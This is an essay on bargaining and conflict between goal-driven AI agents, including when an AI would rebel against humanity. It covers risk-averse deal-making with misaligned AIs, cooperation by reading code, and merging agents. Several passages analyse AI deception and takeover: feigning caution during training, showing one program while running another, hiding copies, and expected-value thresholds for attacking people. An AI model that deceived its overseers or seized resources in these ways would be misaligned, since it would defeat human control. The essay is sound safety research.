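Diminishing returns can be modelled with a square root. If the stamp collector's utility is √s, then 100 stamps give it a utility of 10 and 25 stamps give it 5, so a quarter of the world gives it half of its maximum utility. The fight now has an expected utility of 0.6 × √80, or about 5.37, the same as a guaranteed 28.8 units. For a bottle-cap collector with the same kind of goal, the fight has an expected utility of 0.4 × √80, or about 3.58, the same as a guaranteed 12.8 units.

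Both therefore prefer to divide the world if the stamp collector's share is between 28.8 and 87.2. This bargaining range is 58.4 units wide, compared with 20 for linear collectors, and it depends only partly on the damage a fight would do. If fighting destroyed nothing, linear collectors would have no bargaining range, but these two would still accept any division that gave the stamp collector between 36 and 84.

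Diminishing returns also help in some of the situations where linear collectors had to fight. The table shows the sum of the least that each collector would accept, and a division is possible when this sum is below 100.

| Each collector's estimate of its own chance | Linear goals | Square-root goals |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on the odds (0.6 and 0.4) | 80 | 41.6 |
| Both are optimistic (0.8 and 0.5) | 104 | 71.2 |
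| Each would attack first (0.8 and 0.6) | 112 | 80 |

Diminishing returns make a collector more peaceable, but they also weaken its bargaining position. Suppose the bottle-cap collector has diminishing returns and the stamp collector does not. The bottle-cap collector will accept anything above 12.8 units, while the stamp collector still insists on 48. If the stamp collector can make one final offer, it will demand almost 87.2 units, whereas it could demand only 68 from a rival with linear returns. An agent with diminishing returns therefore has a reason to hide them.

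A collector with a linear goal values the last stamp as much as the first, but it can still become more cautious if stamps get harder to produce. If it uses the best paper first, it gets fewer stamps from each later unit. Since the two collectors fight over these units, the collector has less to gain from winning more of them and is more cautious as a result.

### When each further unit is worth more

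Increasing returns can make a peaceful division impossible. If each collector's utility is the square of its holdings, the fight is worth 0.6 × 80² = 3,840 to the stamp collector, the same as a guaranteed 62 units. It is worth 0.4 × 80² = 2,560 to the bottle-cap collector, the same as about 50.6 guaranteed units. Together they would need over 112 units, so no division satisfies both. Panasenco expects a machine with increasing returns to choose all-out confrontation, though he can't see why anyone would program one.

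The two collectors want to gamble, but they could do so without fighting by drawing lots for the undamaged world, with a 0.6 chance that the stamp collector wins. This lottery is worth 0.6 × 100² = 6,000 to the stamp collector and 0.4 × 100² = 4,000 to the bottle-cap collector, so both prefer it to fighting. But as with the indivisible reactor, the loser would have reason to ignore the result.

A taste for risk can also arise without anyone programming it. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that have to stop when their resources run out, and find that this threat can change which risks it is rational to take. For example, suppose a linear stamp collector holds 5 units and must pay 10 for tonight's electricity. It prefers a 30 per cent chance of gaining 10 units to a certain gain of 4, although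 the gamble is worth only 3 on average, because 4 more units would still leave it short. If it held 12 units, it would turn down an even chance of winning or losing 5, because losing would shut it down. A rival that is about to run out of resources may therefore be more dangerous than one that has plenty.

### Limits in time and place

Conquest usually means giving something up now for more later, so an agent that discounts the future has less reason to attempt it. If the world produces 100 new units of resources every year and the two collectors share them equally, each gets 50. The stamp collector could instead spend this year fighting and make no stamps. It would then have a 0.8 probability of receiving 80 units every year and a 0.2 probability of receiving nothing, for an average of 64 units a year after the fight.

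If each year's stamps count for 0.9 times as much as those of the year before, peace is worth 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500 and fighting is worth 0.9 × 64/(1 − 0.9) = 576, so the collector fights. If they count for only half as much, peace is worth 100 and fighting 64, so it doesn't. The collector fights only when the discount factor is above about 0.78.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result for an AI that humans might shut down. Short-sighted agents do not confront the humans even when the risk of shutdown is considerable, while a practically immortal one might take over "given the slightest opportunity". The second claim seems too strong as a general rule. If the stamp collector's chance of winning were 0.6, it could expect only 48 units a year from fighting, which is worse than 50 however patient it was.

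Impatience also has a drawback, because it weakens the threat of retaliation. Suppose the stamp collector can either keep the peace and get 50 units a year indefinitely, or grab 70 units this year and get nothing afterwards. If it values each year half as much as the one before, peace is worth 100 units in total, so it keeps the peace. If it values each year a fifth as much as the one before, peace is worth only 62.5, so it grabs the 70.

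Limiting a goal to one place doesn't limit where the agent gets its materials. A collector that counts only the stamps in one warehouse can still bring in material from anywhere and build defences around the building. A short running time doesn't guarantee safety either, since Hay's device ran for only one year and still filled the world with stamps.

Time limits can allow an unusually good bargain, though. Suppose the stamp collector cares only about how many stamps exist at midnight on 31 December, and the bottle-cap collector cares only about how many caps exist a year later. If old stamps can be recycled into caps, the stamp collector can use all 100 units of material first and the bottle-cap collector can use all 100 afterwards. The stamp collector has no reason to withhold the material after midnight, but it also has no reason to keep it in good condition for recycling.

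### A small share of a vast supply

A collector with a square-root goal demands 28.8 per cent of the world however large the world is. Its demand stays small only if its utility has a ceiling, as in

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10)

where x is the number of units and e is about 2.718. Ten units give this collector 63 per cent of the utility it could ever have, 30 give it 95 per cent, and 50 give it more than 99. The usual fight is worth about 9.2 certain units to the stamp collector and 5.1 to its rival. In a world of a million units the figures would be almost the same, so the stamp collector would keep the peace for about a thousandth of one per cent of the world.

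The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want to give real AI systems preferences of roughly this shape. Their proposal, *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), builds on work from 2025 by Julian Stastny, Lukas Finnveden and others on making deals with misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Developers would have to offer a great deal to an AI with a linear goal. If it had a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, it would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. It might not believe the offer, and if it received that much, it might soon be able to seize the rest.

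Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AI systems to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing returns. Their main example is the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the system's wealth in dollars. A system with this function would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Economists call this attitude to risk constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent accepts the same bets however rich it is.

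Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.5, and that humans would keep a promise to pay it with probability 0.51. Its utility can't exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5, even if success would give it the whole universe. A promise of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which rises above 0.5 when x is about 394. If the AI discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI that was 90 per cent sure of being paid would accept about $81. The AI could still have stamps as its only terminal goal, in which case it would spend its wages on them.

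Designers may not need to hit this target precisely. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would want about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think might still be a bargain for a superintelligent machine's work. But an AI that is too risk-averse might prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of earning $394.

### Objections to risk-averse AI

The deal works only if the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI almost certain of winning would rebel. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe.

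A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that making AIs risk-averse would remove the "warning shots". A reckless AI might try to take over too early and fail, which would alert everyone, but a risk-averse one would wait until nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI could provide compelling evidence of its misalignment in exchange for payment, without doing damage. That would help researchers, but evidence from a laboratory might alarm governments much less than a failed attack.

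Another objection resembles the case of the collector that guards its 30 stamps. If an AI cares about the number of paperclips in the world, cooperation is risky, because humans will affect that number unpredictably. Taking over would remove this uncertainty. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that the uncertainty has a tiny effect. In one version of their example, the AI wants enough resources for 392.95 paperclips without the uncertainty, and for at most 393.18 with any amount of it. The AI would face the same uncertainty after a failed rebellion, so the uncertainty makes rebellion less attractive too. This reply again requires that the AI be more likely to be paid if it cooperates than to win if it rebels.

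The steepness of the utility function below zero is more troubling. With such a function, an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue ones to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. If an AI cared only about human welfare in this way, it might refuse useful instructions, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Paying the AI reduces the problem, because it can use the money to soften a catastrophe, but Thornley and MacAskill admit that this doesn't solve it completely. They advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

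A risk-averse AI might also be a timid researcher. Thornley notes that an AI with $500 already has 99.3 per cent of its maximum utility. A bonus for excellent work could add at most 0.7 per cent, so the AI would avoid any plan with a 0.7 per cent risk of losing its basic pay. He suggests guaranteeing the $500 almost regardless of what the AI proposes, or lowering it to $100 to leave more room for a bonus. An AI guaranteed $100 would still prefer that to a 63 per cent chance of a successful rebellion.

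Finally, an intelligent AI might decide that it is foolish to prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill agree that the preference looks unwise, but it is consistent with maximising expected utility, so nobody could use it to exploit the AI through a series of bad trades.

### Can training make an AI risk-averse?

Developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world during training, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with the language model Qwen3-8B in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. Before training, the model chose the safe "Cooperate" option in about 2 per cent of the questions with astronomical stakes. After training on small gambles, the figure rose to about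 70 per cent with the best methods, which included fine-tuning it on sample answers. Training it to prefer better answers to worse ones gave 52 per cent, and adjusting its internal activity gave 39 per cent. The change is large, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that it isn't consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing a character instead. They wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control" and trained four models to always behave as they would if given the description. They then changed the form of the test, for instance by hiding the decision inside a larger task or replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely". Two Qwen models made the suitably cautious choice about 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent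 for versions trained on the original kind of question. For the two Gemma models, however, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger one became too cautious to accept good bets close to the borderline.

Answers to hypothetical questions are also weak evidence about what an AI would do with a real opportunity. An ambitious AI that understood its situation could give cautious answers until its training was over. Thornley and MacAskill take this risk seriously, but think risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it can deceive people this way.

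As a side effect, character training also strengthened the preference for immediate rewards in all four of Dhoot and colleagues' models. In the example of the yearly harvest, a collector with that preference would be less likely to start a long war but more likely to break an agreement for a quick gain.

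## How a division could be enforced, or two agents merged into one

An agreement between the collectors lasts only if neither would gain by breaking it. Suppose for now that they are equally strong and have agreed to use 50 units each. Each can keep to the deal or raid the other's stores, and any raiding destroys 20 units. The table gives the stamp collector's units first.

| | Bottle-cap collector keeps the deal | Bottle-cap collector raids |
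|---|---|---|
| Stamp collector keeps the deal | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| Stamp collector raids | 70, 10 | 40, 40 |

Each collector gets more by raiding whatever its rival does: 70 instead of 50 if the rival keeps the deal, and 40 instead of 10 if the rival raids. Both therefore raid and end up with 40, although both would prefer 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call keeping the deal cooperating and raiding defecting. Several remedies could make the deal hold, from meeting again to building a single new agent.

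### Repeated dealing, hostages and threats

If the world produces 100 new units every year, a raider has to reckon with raids in return. It gets 70 units once and 40 a year afterwards, instead of 50 a year. Let δ be the probability that the dealings continue for another year. Keeping the deal is better when

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 70 + 40δ/(1 − δ)

which holds if δ is at least 2/3. The collectors mustn't know which year will be the last. If they did, both would raid in that year, since no retaliation could follow. They would then have no reason to hold back in the year before, and the deal would unravel all the way to the start. Repetition also does nothing to prevent a raid that destroys the victim, and it does little to restrain a collector that is growing stronger and has less to fear from retaliation each year.

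*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition with other remedies by having six language models play four games of this general kind. When the models played each game once with no remedy, all of them defected throughout. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when the models' partners varied. A reputation system addresses that problem by showing each player what its new partner did in earlier games, but in a world with only two collectors, nobody else would learn of a broken deal.

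A hostage can enforce a deal even if the collectors deal only once. Raiding gains a collector 20 units, so it would keep the deal if its rival could respond to a raid by destroying machinery that the raider values at 25 units. The hostage has to be valuable to its owner and nearly worthless to its holder, or the holder will keep it. Such a hostage is hard for the collectors to find, because each can use almost anything as material. If a stamp collector hands over 25 finished stamps, for example, its rival can make them into 25 caps.

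A stamp maximiser's threat to retaliate after a raid may not be believable. Burning the raider's warehouses would use energy and make no stamps, so the maximiser wouldn't do it unless it expected further dealings. A device that retaliated automatically would be more convincing, provided the rival could check that it worked. The division also depends heavily on how much each agent can destroy, as a reader, Luke Perrin, pointed out in a comment on Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge’s Older Brother*. If a weak agent could ruin its own star systems and 99 per cent of a stronger agent's, Perrin would expect them to divide everything about equally. If the weak agent could ruin only its own systems, the stronger one could probably extort some of them.

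### An outside enforcer

A third party could make raiding unprofitable by enforcing a contract that requires a raider to give its victim 35 units. A lone raider then ends up with 70 − 35 = 35 and its victim with 10 + 35 = 45. If both raid, the transfers cancel out and each ends up with 40. An agent now does better by keeping the deal whether its rival keeps it (50 rather than 35) or raids (45 rather than 40).

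A mediator can enforce a division without payments. Each collector can let the mediator choose its move, and both know in advance what rule the mediator will follow. If both delegate, the mediator keeps the deal for both. If only one does, the mediator raids the other on its behalf. A collector whose rival has delegated can therefore get at most 40 by refusing, so it does better to delegate too.

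In theory, repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Tewolde and colleagues found that their effectiveness differed greatly in practice. Contracts and mediation worked best, and all four methods worked better in simulated populations where the more successful models became more common.

But the experimental software carried out every contract automatically. In the world of 100 units, an enforcer able to take 35 units from a raider might be able to take all 100, and it would have its own goal. The computer engineer Wei Dai encountered this problem in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* (2008). He imagined groups of minds combining, supervised by a trusted third party, until only two groups were left, and asked who would then be the third party.

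### Programs that read each other

Two programs may not need an enforcer, because each can read the other before it acts. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who each submit a program to a shared computer, where each program can compare its own text with the other's. For the prisoner's dilemma, he proposed a short program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

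If both collectors submit this program, both keep the deal and get 50 units. A collector that submits anything else faces a raid and gets at most 40. Neither can gain by changing its program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The arrangement works even if the players meet only once.

He also proved, more generally, that programs of this type can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. The original collectors expect 48 and 32 units from a fight. If fighting is the worst that either can do to the other, programs could enforce any division in the bargaining range, from 48 to 68 units for the stamp collector, but they don't determine which division the collectors choose.

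The identical-text rule is fragile. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two otherwise identical programs will defect against each other if a single comment differs, even though comments have no effect on what a program does. Collectors built by different hobbyists would almost certainly have different code, so they would defect too.

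### Cooperation by proof

A collector needs to know how its rival will behave, however the rival's code is written. It can try to predict this by running the rival's program, but if that program also runs the collector's, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, instead of running that program. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot and get cooperation in return.

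It is much less clear what two FairBots would do, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. The answer depends on Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove, for some statement, that the statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Let A mean that the stamp collector's FairBot cooperates, and B that the bottle-cap collector's does. The system can establish the first four steps below by examining the two programs.

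1. If A has a proof, then B is true, because the bottle-cap collector's program cooperates when it finds such a proof. Likewise, if B has a proof, then A is true.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof.
6. Both programs find the proofs they are looking for, and both keep the deal.

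As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, Step 1 describes only what the program would do if a proof existed. It doesn't assume that one does. The same argument can't lead to mutual defection, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof and otherwise defects.

Two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and so do some that use different proof systems. A real program can't search for proofs forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result also holds for programs that check every proof up to a large enough length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since put the theory of such limited programs into a form that a computer can check, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

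FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, since FairBot could safely defect. Their PrudentBot therefore also requires proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits the unconditional cooperator. A stamp collector designed this way would keep a deal with a rival that could retaliate, but would take resources from a rival that never would.

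*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) also proposes a way to make simulation work. Each program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 runs on average, and two such programs always cooperate. A collector that raids one of these programs gets 70 units when the program cooperates outright and 40 otherwise, an average of 41.5, so it would do better to keep the deal.

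### Shown code, running code and hidden copies

All of these results assume that the program a collector shows is the one that controls it. A stamp collector could publish FairBot's code and run something else. Tennenholtz's players avoid this by using a shared computer, but in the world of 100 units someone would have to build and guard that computer. A collector could also run the right program during an inspection and replace it afterwards.

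A stamp collector could also have a hidden copy that builds weapons in a distant cave while the one under inspection keeps every promise. Searching every cave might be hopeless, so it may be easier to account for the resources, since any units that aren't in stamps, caps or known machinery must be somewhere else.

Some agents may also be impossible to read. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to use them to prove how it will behave in future. Even ordinary code is hard to analyse if its author wants to mislead. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), the top three programs in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played at random, because attempts to analyse it had failed so badly.

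A collector may be willing to reveal its code but not its weapons plans. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with private information, using programs whose moves and disclosures both depend on the other program.

Imperfect inspection can still deter raiding. Suppose the inspector never mistakes an honest program for a raider and detects a disguised raider with probability q. A detected raider gets 40 units and an undetected one gets 70, so raiding yields 70 − 30q on average, which is less than 50 whenever q is above 2/3. Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency more generally by giving each program only a probability estimate of which program it faces. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when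 the more successful programs spread through a population.

### Tests with language models

Language models can read programs that no proof search could handle. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict.

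Those scores comfortably exceed the two-thirds needed above, but the task was easier. The strategies came from a public library and were not written to fool a language model. A raider that knew how its rival read code would write code the rival was likely to misread.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses two points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

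The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit others and were the only ones to use feints often, yet they didn't score much better than their opponents. Over time, the programs read the opponent's code less while they ran, and the agents studied it between rounds instead. An automated judge classed only about 10 per cent of the later programs as unrelated to what the opponent had done before. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types multiplied, the pure score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established in the prisoner's dilemma. Visible code therefore made cooperation possible but didn't guarantee it. The agents also had much better access to each other's programs than rivals outside a laboratory would.

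In Glass's game, each player writes its strategy in ordinary prose instead of code, and everyone can read it. One player, the dictator, either splits a prize equally with the other or takes all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Among nine strategies, the best was one that shares with exactly those players that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. When the winning strategy played against itself, its text was consistent with both sharing and taking, much as with two FairBots, and the model chose sharing.

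Two features of the game limit how far its results apply to the collectors. The judge applies whatever text a player has published, so nobody can announce one strategy and follow another. The players also get diminishing returns from the prize. When it is 60, the recipient gains about five times as much value from receiving half as the dictator loses by giving it up. Two players with linear goals who each took one turn as dictator would get 60 in total whether they both shared the prize or both kept it, so they would gain nothing from cooperating.

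### Adopting a goal of keeping the deal

Instead of proving what its present program will do, a collector could change its goal so that it would not want to break the deal. This could solve the problem of the growing rival, whose promise of half the world failed because it would later expect 72 units from a fight. Suppose that this bottle-cap collector adds a penalty to its utility function:

V(s, c) = c, minus 30 if it has broken the agreement

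A later attack would be worth 72 − 30 = 42 to it, less than the 50 it gets by keeping the agreement. The stamp collector can expect 50 units from peace and 48 from fighting now, so it has no reason to attack.

The bottle-cap collector has good reason to add the penalty to its goal, because it judges the change by its old goal and expects 50 caps with the penalty and 32 from an immediate fight without it. Afterwards, its tendency to preserve its goals would help keep the peace. It has no reason to remove the penalty, because a future in which it does so and then attacks still contains a broken agreement, which its new goal penalizes.

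The rival still has to verify the change, so the problems of fake code and hidden copies remain. The wording also matters, because if the clause forbids attacks but doesn't mention electricity, the bottle-cap collector could cut off the stamp collector's power supply. A more thorough change would give both collectors the same goal.

### Building a merged agent

Dai compares AIs that want to cooperate to companies, which can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what the other side conceals. Merging avoids some of this, but the larger company loses more through managers and staff who pursue their own interests. Two AIs could avoid that loss by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then transferring all their information and property to it. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it, which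 Dai thinks would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. He suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single AI. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he argues that merging is one reason to expect AIs to coordinate much more easily than humans do.

Alexander's story named a version of this idea the "values handshake". A newly built superintelligence reasons that an older and stronger one probably exists somewhere, so it simulates the older one and negotiates with the simulation. They agree on a policy for all such meetings. Some pairs will adopt the average of their values, while in others the stronger will leave the weaker alone with its own star system. In the story, each exchanges an even chance of total defeat for near-certainty that its values will survive. The bargain is not verified and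 depends on each being able to predict the other.

A real merger would need a safe way for the agents to hand over their resources. If the stamp collector transfers its 50 units to the new agent first, the bottle-cap collector could keep its own 50 and attack. They could instead transfer one unit at a time, so that neither risks much, and once the new agent is stronger than both of its makers, it can enforce the rest of the deal. Either agent could still cheat by hiding resources or copies of itself. Merging is also harder to define for systems like today's language models, which have no explicit utility function to average, though two such systems might still design a successor that served both.

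### Why a weighted average fails

Suppose the collectors build a merged agent that maximises 0.6s + 0.4c. A unit adds 0.6 to the agent's utility if made into a stamp and 0.4 if made into a cap, so the agent turns all 100 units into stamps. It would do the same with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The bottle-cap collector can foresee this and would rather fight. If the weights are equal, every division of the 100 units scores 50, so the agent has no reason to choose the one the collectors agreed on.

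Dai (2008) describes a similar case in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. One AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe to become paperclips, another wants at least 60 per cent to become staples, and neither gets any value from a smaller share. A merged agent that added up their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge.

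The collectors can choose a different rule. If they want 58 stamps and 42 caps, the merged agent could maximise the smaller of s/58 and c/42, which is highest at that division. Alternatively, it could draw lots once at the start, with a 0.58 chance of making only stamps and a 0.42 chance of making only caps. Collectors with linear utility would value this just as highly. A lottery is the only fair solution for Dai's two AIs, because an equal split would satisfy neither. After a merger, the loser would have no army to overturn the result with, unlike the loser of the draw for the indivisible reactor.

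A weighted sum does work if both goals have diminishing returns. An agent that maximises 0.54√s + 0.46√c makes about 58 stamps and 42 caps, because each extra stamp adds less than the one before.

### Choosing the shares

The figures of 58 and 42 come from a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Each side starts from what it would get without a deal, and the rule selects the division that maximises the product of their gains. The original collectors expect 48 and 32 units from a fight. If the stamp collector gets x units, the product is

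(x − 48) × (100 − x − 32) = (x − 48) × (68 − x)

The product is 2 × 18 = 36 at x = 50 and 12 × 8 = 96 at x = 60. It reaches its maximum of 100 at x = 58, where each collector gains 10 units. With linear goals, the rule therefore gives each collector half of the 20 units saved by not fighting.

Nash derived his rule from a few conditions. The deal must waste nothing, treat players in identical positions alike, and stay the same if an option that nobody chose disappears. It also can't depend on the scale of a player's utility function. If the stamp collector counted each stamp as 1,000 instead of 1, its choices would be the same and the Nash division would still be 58 to 42, but a merged agent that maximized the sum of the two utilities would turn the whole world into stamps.

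However, the rule favors an agent that is stronger or more willing to risk a fight. If both collectors have square-root goals, the stamp collector gets about 59 units. If only the bottle-cap collector has one, the stamp collector gets about 69.5, because its rival is more eager to avoid a fight. If the stamp collector could raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7 before the talks, its share would rise from 58 to 66. It would therefore gain by spending up to 8 units on weapons that nobody intended to use, unless the two merged before an arms race began.

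### Makers with different beliefs

The collectors may also disagree about facts, and averaging their beliefs can be as bad as averaging their goals. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs money worth 2. The AIs favour different combinations, and each is 90 per cent sure of its own. Each would try its combination, because the expected gain of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would consider each combination only 45 per cent likely to be right. It would expect only 1.35 from an attempt, so it would leave the safe shut. The two AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

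In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what a merged agent should do if its makers know they disagree and neither changes their mind. His example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

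A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's utilities fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. Critch proved that an agent must do two things if its plan is to leave no improvement that both makers would accept. It must judge each maker's prospects by that maker's own beliefs, and it must multiply each maker's weight by the probability that the maker gave to what the agent has since observed. Suppose the collectors start with equal weights, and on each of three days the stamp collector gave the day's observation a probability of 0.8 while the bottle-cap collector gave it 0.4. The ratio of their weights is then 0.8³ to 0.4³, or 8 to 1. If the makers had the same beliefs, the ratio would never change.

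If two linear collectors make the same kind of bet as Alice and Bob, with the whole world as the prize, the stamp collector expects 90 stamps and the bottle-cap collector expects 90 caps. Only 100 units exist, so at least one of them must be badly mistaken, and the loser gets nothing. If they disagree because one has information the other lacks, they would do better to share it before betting.

Critch lists this among the problems his result leaves open. The result also doesn't ensure that both makers do better than they would by walking away, since a plan that serves only Alice can satisfy his condition. It doesn't stop them from lying either. A stamp collector that could expect 48 units from a fight, but convinced its rival that it could expect 54, would raise its Nash share from 58 to 61.

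### Two goals and one agent

If the merger succeeds, the world contains 58 stamps and 42 caps, and neither of the original collectors needs to survive, because the merged agent will pursue both goals. If the stamp collector's goal refers to stamps in its own collection, the makers have to define that collection so that it can still exist after the stamp collector is gone.

Two separate agents could agree to the same division by treaty, but they would have to keep watching each other. If that used up 6 units, 94 would be left for stamps and caps. The merged agent has nobody to watch, at least while there are no other rivals. It pursues both goals, giving each a share of the world, and would recycle the two old machines into stamps and caps because it has no other use for them.

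## What happens when one agent is much stronger

In most of the examples so far, each collector could seriously damage the other. Suppose instead that the stamp collector would win a fight with probability 0.99, and that the fight would destroy only one of the 100 units. The winner would get the remaining 99 units, so the expected result of fighting is 0.99 × 99 = 98.01 stamps for the stamp collector and 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 caps for the bottle-cap collector. Both would rather divide the units than fight if the bottle-cap collector gets between 0.99 and 1.99 of them.

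Both agents can still gain from a bargain, because a fight still wastes resources. But if the stamp collector can make one final offer, the bottle-cap collector gets barely more than 0.99 units, and even under Nash's bargaining rule it gets only 1.49.

A share this small may not keep the weaker agent running. If the bottle-cap collector needs three units for its press and computers, no division in the range gives it enough. It cares only about caps, so it might accept 1.49 units' worth of them and let the stamp collector recycle it. People could hardly accept a deal like that. They need land, food and warmth to live, and these may take more than they are strong enough to win.

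In the general formula, the weaker side can get at least (1 − p)(1 − d) of the world and at most d more than that, where p is the stronger side's chance of winning and d is the fraction that fighting destroys. If the stronger side is certain to win, the minimum is zero and the maximum is d. If fighting also destroys nothing, the weaker side can get nothing by bargaining. The weaker side then survives only if it can still do some harm, or if the stronger side's goal gives it a reason to leave the weaker side alone.

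### The harm a loser can still do

A collector that is certain to lose a fight can still bargain if it can destroy 10 units before it loses. The stamp collector would then do better to leave the weaker collector anything up to 10 units than to fight. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of armies that burned their own crops as they retreated. It also mentions that humans might build a "dead hand", a system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if the AIs took over. Russia's system of that name could launch nuclear weapons even after an attack had killed the country's leaders.

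A threat is believable if a device carries it out automatically, but a much stronger agent would look for a way to disable the device before attacking. People would also face the risk of the device going off by mistake.

Weaker agents might also protect themselves by being hard to understand. The abstract of a talk on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), predicts that entities in conflict will make their structure so complex that competitors waste resources on sensing and modelling it. It calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and suggests that this waste gives all sides a reason to prefer peace. Some weaker entities could survive among stronger ones because setting a problem can be much easier than solving it. This argument relies on P ≠ NP, an unproven conjecture in computer science, which implies that some problems have answers that are quick to check but no method that always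 finds them quickly.

For example, if the bottle-cap collector uses one unit to hide five others, and the stamp collector would need six units to find them, the stamp collector is better off leaving them hidden. Complexity is much less useful for protecting something in plain view. A collector that wants a vault's metal can melt the vault, even if nobody can pick its lock.

### When an attack is worth the risk

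An agent's decision to attack also depends on what it would get by not attacking. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) compares an AI's expected utility from cooperating with what it would get from successful and failed aggression. He argues that the drives Omohundro described are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so, because such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try.

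If cooperation is worth C, victory W and defeat L, the AI attacks when

p × W + (1 − p) × L > C

Suppose the stamp collector would get 99 units if it attacked humanity and won, and nothing if it lost. If humans let it have 20 units in peace, it attacks when its chance of winning is above 20/99, or about 0.2. If they let it have 60, it attacks only when its chance is above about 0.61. Once its chance of winning reaches 0.99, humans would have to leave it more than 98 units to prevent an attack.

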